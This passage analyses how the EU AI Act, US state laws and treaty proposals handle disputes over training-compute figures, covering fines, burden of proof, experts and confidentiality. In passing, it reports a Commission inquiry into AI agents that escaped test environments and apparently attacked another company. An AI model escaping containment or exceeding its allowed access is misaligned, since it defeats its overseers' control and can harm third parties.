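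Developers and the Commission could also dispute when the Act begins to apply. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers doubt whether the Act covers models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the European market. But Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of part of the Act's preamble, indicates that the duty to notify can begin before training starts. A developer under investigation before a model's release could cite the official's statement in its defense, and the Commission could respond by citing the preamble.

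### Fines and the right to answer

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the 15 million applies to companies with a turnover below 500 million. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the Act's rules or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent or 7.5 million euros for failing to supply information, but Article 101 has only one maximum for all these offences. A developer that falsifies its chip-hours therefore risks as large a fine as one that fails to notify.

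The Commission also has to find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that made a careful estimate, within the 30 per cent margin that the guidelines allow, could argue that it did neither. The developer might then avoid a fine, but its model would still be above the threshold.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. Under the implementing regulation, the developer then has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in at most 50 pages. Annexes that contain only evidence don't count towards the limit, so the developer can attach its job logs. The regulation does not mention an oral hearing.

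The developer also has restricted access to the Commission's file. It receives the documents cited in the findings with other companies' secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it names in advance can see the unredacted file, and they may not share the contents with their client. If the case depended on a cloud company's records, the engineers who ran the cluster might have to explain a discrepancy without seeing all the evidence for it.

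Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the Act gives developers further procedural rights by referring to Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. Article 18 requires authorities to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to appeal. The company also normally gets at least ten working days to comment before the measure takes effect.

The Commission has five years from the end of the offence to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The implementing regulation does not require developers to keep job logs for that long, so a developer that deletes them after a year may have no evidence to defend itself with in the fourth year.

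A developer can ask the EU's courts to annul a designation or a fine, normally within two months. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. On other decisions, the courts check the facts and the law but tend to leave complex technical assessments to the Commission unless it made an obvious error. They would probably correct a calculation that wrongly included or left out a factor of two, but they would be less likely to replace the Commission's utilisation figure of 40 per cent with the developer's 36 per cent if both were reasonable.

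### The first months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 obliges developers to supply the requested information.

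According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described similar subjects in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. None of these accounts mentions training compute.

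On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office was then still analysing the answers to its first requests. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Journalists would find an understated compute figure much harder to notice than an attack on another company.

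*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter whose signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories, who include several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament, urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as compute use. Staffing is part of the problem. Christoph calls the unit that oversees the riskiest models small, and cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

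### Disputes under American laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't appear to require developers to report a FLOP figure, so a developer has no official number to correct or appeal. A developer and the state could still disagree about whether training a model took more than 10^26 operations, and therefore whether the law applies.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A false compute figure would break this rule only if it misled people about one of those subjects. New York's Attorney General can seek penalties for violations, including false statements, of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones.

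A judge would decide such a case, and the Attorney General would normally have to show that the developer had more likely than not crossed the threshold. Chip-hours alone would rarely be enough to show this, because total training compute also depends on utilisation.

Illinois is due to require outside audits from 2028. An auditor could find a mistake in a compute calculation if the audit covered it, but the auditor's opinion would not be binding. California's AB 1405, which concerns a register of AI auditors, could make it easier to find a qualified auditor, but a register can't settle a disagreement about the auditor's findings. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and creates no right to a ruling. None of these measures appears to give a developer a way to contest a FLOP figure outside the courts.

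### Clarification under treaties

Proposals for AI treaties have concentrated on detecting violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Six include challenge inspections, which one state can demand in another, and three include re-running declared work. The paper lists dispute resolution as one of the tasks of a treaty's institutions but does not study it.

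The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a procedure that could be adapted. Under its Article IX:

1. A state that doubts another's compliance can ask it for clarification, and the other state has ten days to answer.
2. The doubting state can also go through the Executive Council, on which 41 member states sit. The Council forwards the request within 24 hours, and the other state again has ten days.
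3. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can seek more information and call for a group of experts to examine what is available.
4. If the doubt remains 60 days after the request to the Council, the state can ask for a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, in which all member states sit.
5. A state can also demand a challenge inspection. The Council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention.

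The inspectors report what they found, and the Council considers whether a violation occurred. The inspected state must make every reasonable effort to show that it complied. It may keep inspectors away from sensitive equipment, but must then try to answer their questions by other means.

Ten days would give a developer enough time to correct an arithmetic error or explain what it had counted, but not to re-run segments of its training. A quick, routine exchange like this could resolve many honest disagreements before anyone made an accusation. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are a less encouraging precedent, since no state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. The threat of inspection may have deterred violations, but states may also prefer to live with their doubts because demanding an inspection is so hostile. An authority that could only accept a declaration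 or open a formal case might also leave its doubts unresolved.

### Who should have to prove what

The AI Act makes the developer prove that a model above the threshold is safe enough to escape classification, but it doesn't specify who has to prove that the model crossed the threshold.

Ordinary legal principle favours putting the burden of proof on the authority. In EU competition law, for example, the Commission has to prove an infringement before it can fine a company. Honest developers can't document every chip-hour, so if they bore the burden, a gap in their records could lose them the case.

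The developer runs the cluster and decides which logs to keep. If the authority had to prove everything, a dishonest developer would do best to keep as few records as possible.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a much stricter rule from one treaty proposal, under which operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. That could make sense if one missed violation might be catastrophic, but it would be hard to justify for a commercial model with a 10 per cent residual, especially when the most likely explanation is poor record-keeping.

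The burden of proof could also vary with how serious the consequence is. A modest doubt should be enough for the authority to demand more records. Classifying a model is more serious, and a fine is the most serious of the three, so to impose a fine the authority should have to prove both that the developer crossed the threshold and that it was at fault.

### Whether to trust the meter or the declaration

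A rule could presume that either the metered or the declared figure is right until somebody disproves it. The argument for presuming the meter is right is that it records the run as it happens, before anyone knows what the dispute will be about. Billing records are also safeguarded by the customer, who paid for the hours and so had a reason to complain at the time if the count was too high.

One reason to favour the declaration is that it can include work the meter did not record, such as data generation on other chips. The European guidelines also let developers choose their method and use their best judgement, and presuming the result wrong would largely defeat that freedom. But the developer has an obvious interest in the figure, which the meter's owner may not share.

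It would be reasonable to presume that the meter's count of chip-hours is correct. In the hypothetical case, the 8.0 million chip-hours would stand unless the developer could point to a specific fault, such as a period counted twice. There would be no presumption in either side's favour about the number of operations, because converting hours into operations requires a utilisation figure that the meter doesn't supply. If the developer owns the data centre and the only meter is its own software, even the hours should not be presumed correct.

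### Who appoints the expert

The implementing regulation lets the Commission appoint outside experts for its evaluations. It can choose them from the scientific panel or from a standing list. It must consider any ownership, staff or contractual links they have with AI developers, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object that an expert is not independent but cannot veto the appointment.

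Letting the Commission choose the expert is quick and prevents a developer from blocking every candidate. Its weakness is that the Commission also investigates the case and decides whether to impose a fine. Letting each side bring its own expert would test the evidence more thoroughly, but could leave officials with two incompatible estimates of utilisation and no way to choose between them.

The best candidates may also be hard to appoint. Few people outside AI companies and chip makers have run a cluster of 10,000 chips, and Christoph says there are few independent evaluators for leading models. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude much of the relevant expertise, but relaxing it would invite complaints of bias.

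An independent body could instead choose one expert from a list that developers and the authority had both approved before any dispute arose. The expert should decide only technical questions, such as how many operations the chips repeated. Whether those operations count towards the threshold is a legal question, on which the expert's opinion should carry no special weight.

### How to protect secrets

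Job logs can reveal the size of a developer's models, which experiments it tried and how much it spent on them. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, explain that the EU AI Act directs sensitive information to smaller audiences, who must keep it confidential. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets. The Act's preamble extends a duty of confidentiality to everyone involved in applying the Act (European Commission, *Recital 167*). The Commission must also check that an expert has adequate security before appointing them.

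Giving the authority full logs lets it look for things that the developer didn't mention. If it receives only the results of agreed tests, it learns only what those tests cover. But nobody can undo a leak, and cloud records may contain the secrets of customers who have nothing to do with the case.

An authority could limit the risk by restricting who sees what. Officials would receive totals for each type of work, the expert would read the job logs in a secure room, and the model's parameters and training data would stay on a cluster both sides trusted. The expert's report would then need enough detail for a court to review it, or the developer would lose its right to a meaningful appeal.

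Companies can also misuse confidentiality claims to withhold evidence. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may require a company to justify each claim. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

### What applies while a case is open

Under the AI Act, a model's classification as having systemic risk triggers the associated duties, even while an investigation is open. A developer that disputes the compute figure and loses may therefore have been in breach throughout the dispute. Challenging a Commission decision in court doesn't automatically suspend it, although the Court can order a suspension.

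Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs both prima facie evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A disagreement about FLOP would be very unlikely to meet that test without evidence that the model was dangerous.

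There is a good argument for applying the stricter duties provisionally, because a developer can stop a risk assessment that proves unnecessary, while some harms are irreversible. However, an authority with a weak case could then impose the full burden of the law just by opening an investigation, and would have little reason to finish it.

It seems fairer to let the developer keep the model on the market, but require it to preserve all its logs and checkpoints and start assessing the model's risks. These provisional duties could lapse after six months unless the authority had reached a decision or the developer had caused the delay.

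### The hypothetical run from notice to decision

Suppose the AI Office notices that the hypothetical developer's 9 × 10^24 FLOP is close to the threshold and questions the developer's reconciliation. The dates below are invented, but the 21 days the developer has to submit observations is the legal minimum.

| Day | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI Office requests job logs | 0.80 million chip-hours have no explanation |
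| 30 | The developer replies | Records prove another 0.20 million hours of idle time but support only 0.03 million of the 0.28 million claimed for evaluation |
| 90 | An expert reports on a benchmark | MFU was between 38 and 42 per cent |
| 100 | The Commission sends preliminary findings | It alleges that the developer should have notified it |
| 121 | The developer's observations are due | It has no new records |
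| 150 | The Commission decides | The outcome depends on the burden of proof |

The benchmark required the developer's cooperation, because it is unclear whether the Commission could have insisted on using the training cluster.

The reply explained some of the missing hours but cast doubt on others, so the residual rose slightly to 0.85 million chip-hours. If all of those hours went into training at 40 per cent MFU, the total was 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. Across the expert's range for MFU, this upper limit varies from 9.7 × 10^24 to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. If none of the hours went into work that counts towards the total, the declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP is correct.

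**If the Commission has to prove that the model crossed the threshold,** it loses. At 40 per cent MFU, it would have to show that 0.70 million of the 0.85 million unexplained chip-hours, or 82 per cent, went into training that counts, and it has no checkpoints or traffic records to show this. At 38 per cent MFU, the model could not have reached the threshold even if all the unexplained chip-hours had gone into training it. The Commission closes the case and the developer has no additional duties. The Commission can reopen the case if the developer's information turns out to have been incomplete or misleading.

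**If the developer has to prove that the model stayed below the threshold,** it must rule out the highest total that fits the evidence, 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. It could do so by proving that another 0.49 million chip-hours don't count toward the total, equivalent to the whole cluster standing idle for about 49 hours. The developer has no such proof, so the Commission treats the model as posing systemic risk.

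An honest developer with poor logs would lose if it had to prove its declaration correct, while one that had concealed 10^24 FLOP of training could win if the authority had to prove the declaration wrong. The burden could be divided, so that the developer has to produce proper records but gets the benefit of any remaining doubt. The result would then depend on which records it had to keep. The European documentation form requires the number of chip-days to one significant figure and no job logs, so the developer could claim that its records were complete, and win. If, before the run began, the authority had required a log of every job, the same gaps would count against the developer.

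The Commission could also separately pursue the developer's claim that it used 0.28 million chip-hours for evaluation. Missing logs don't prove that the claim was false, but if the developer knew or should have known that the figure was far too high, it supplied misleading information. With an annual turnover of 2 billion euros, it could be fined up to 60 million euros for that alone, even if its model had never crossed the threshold.
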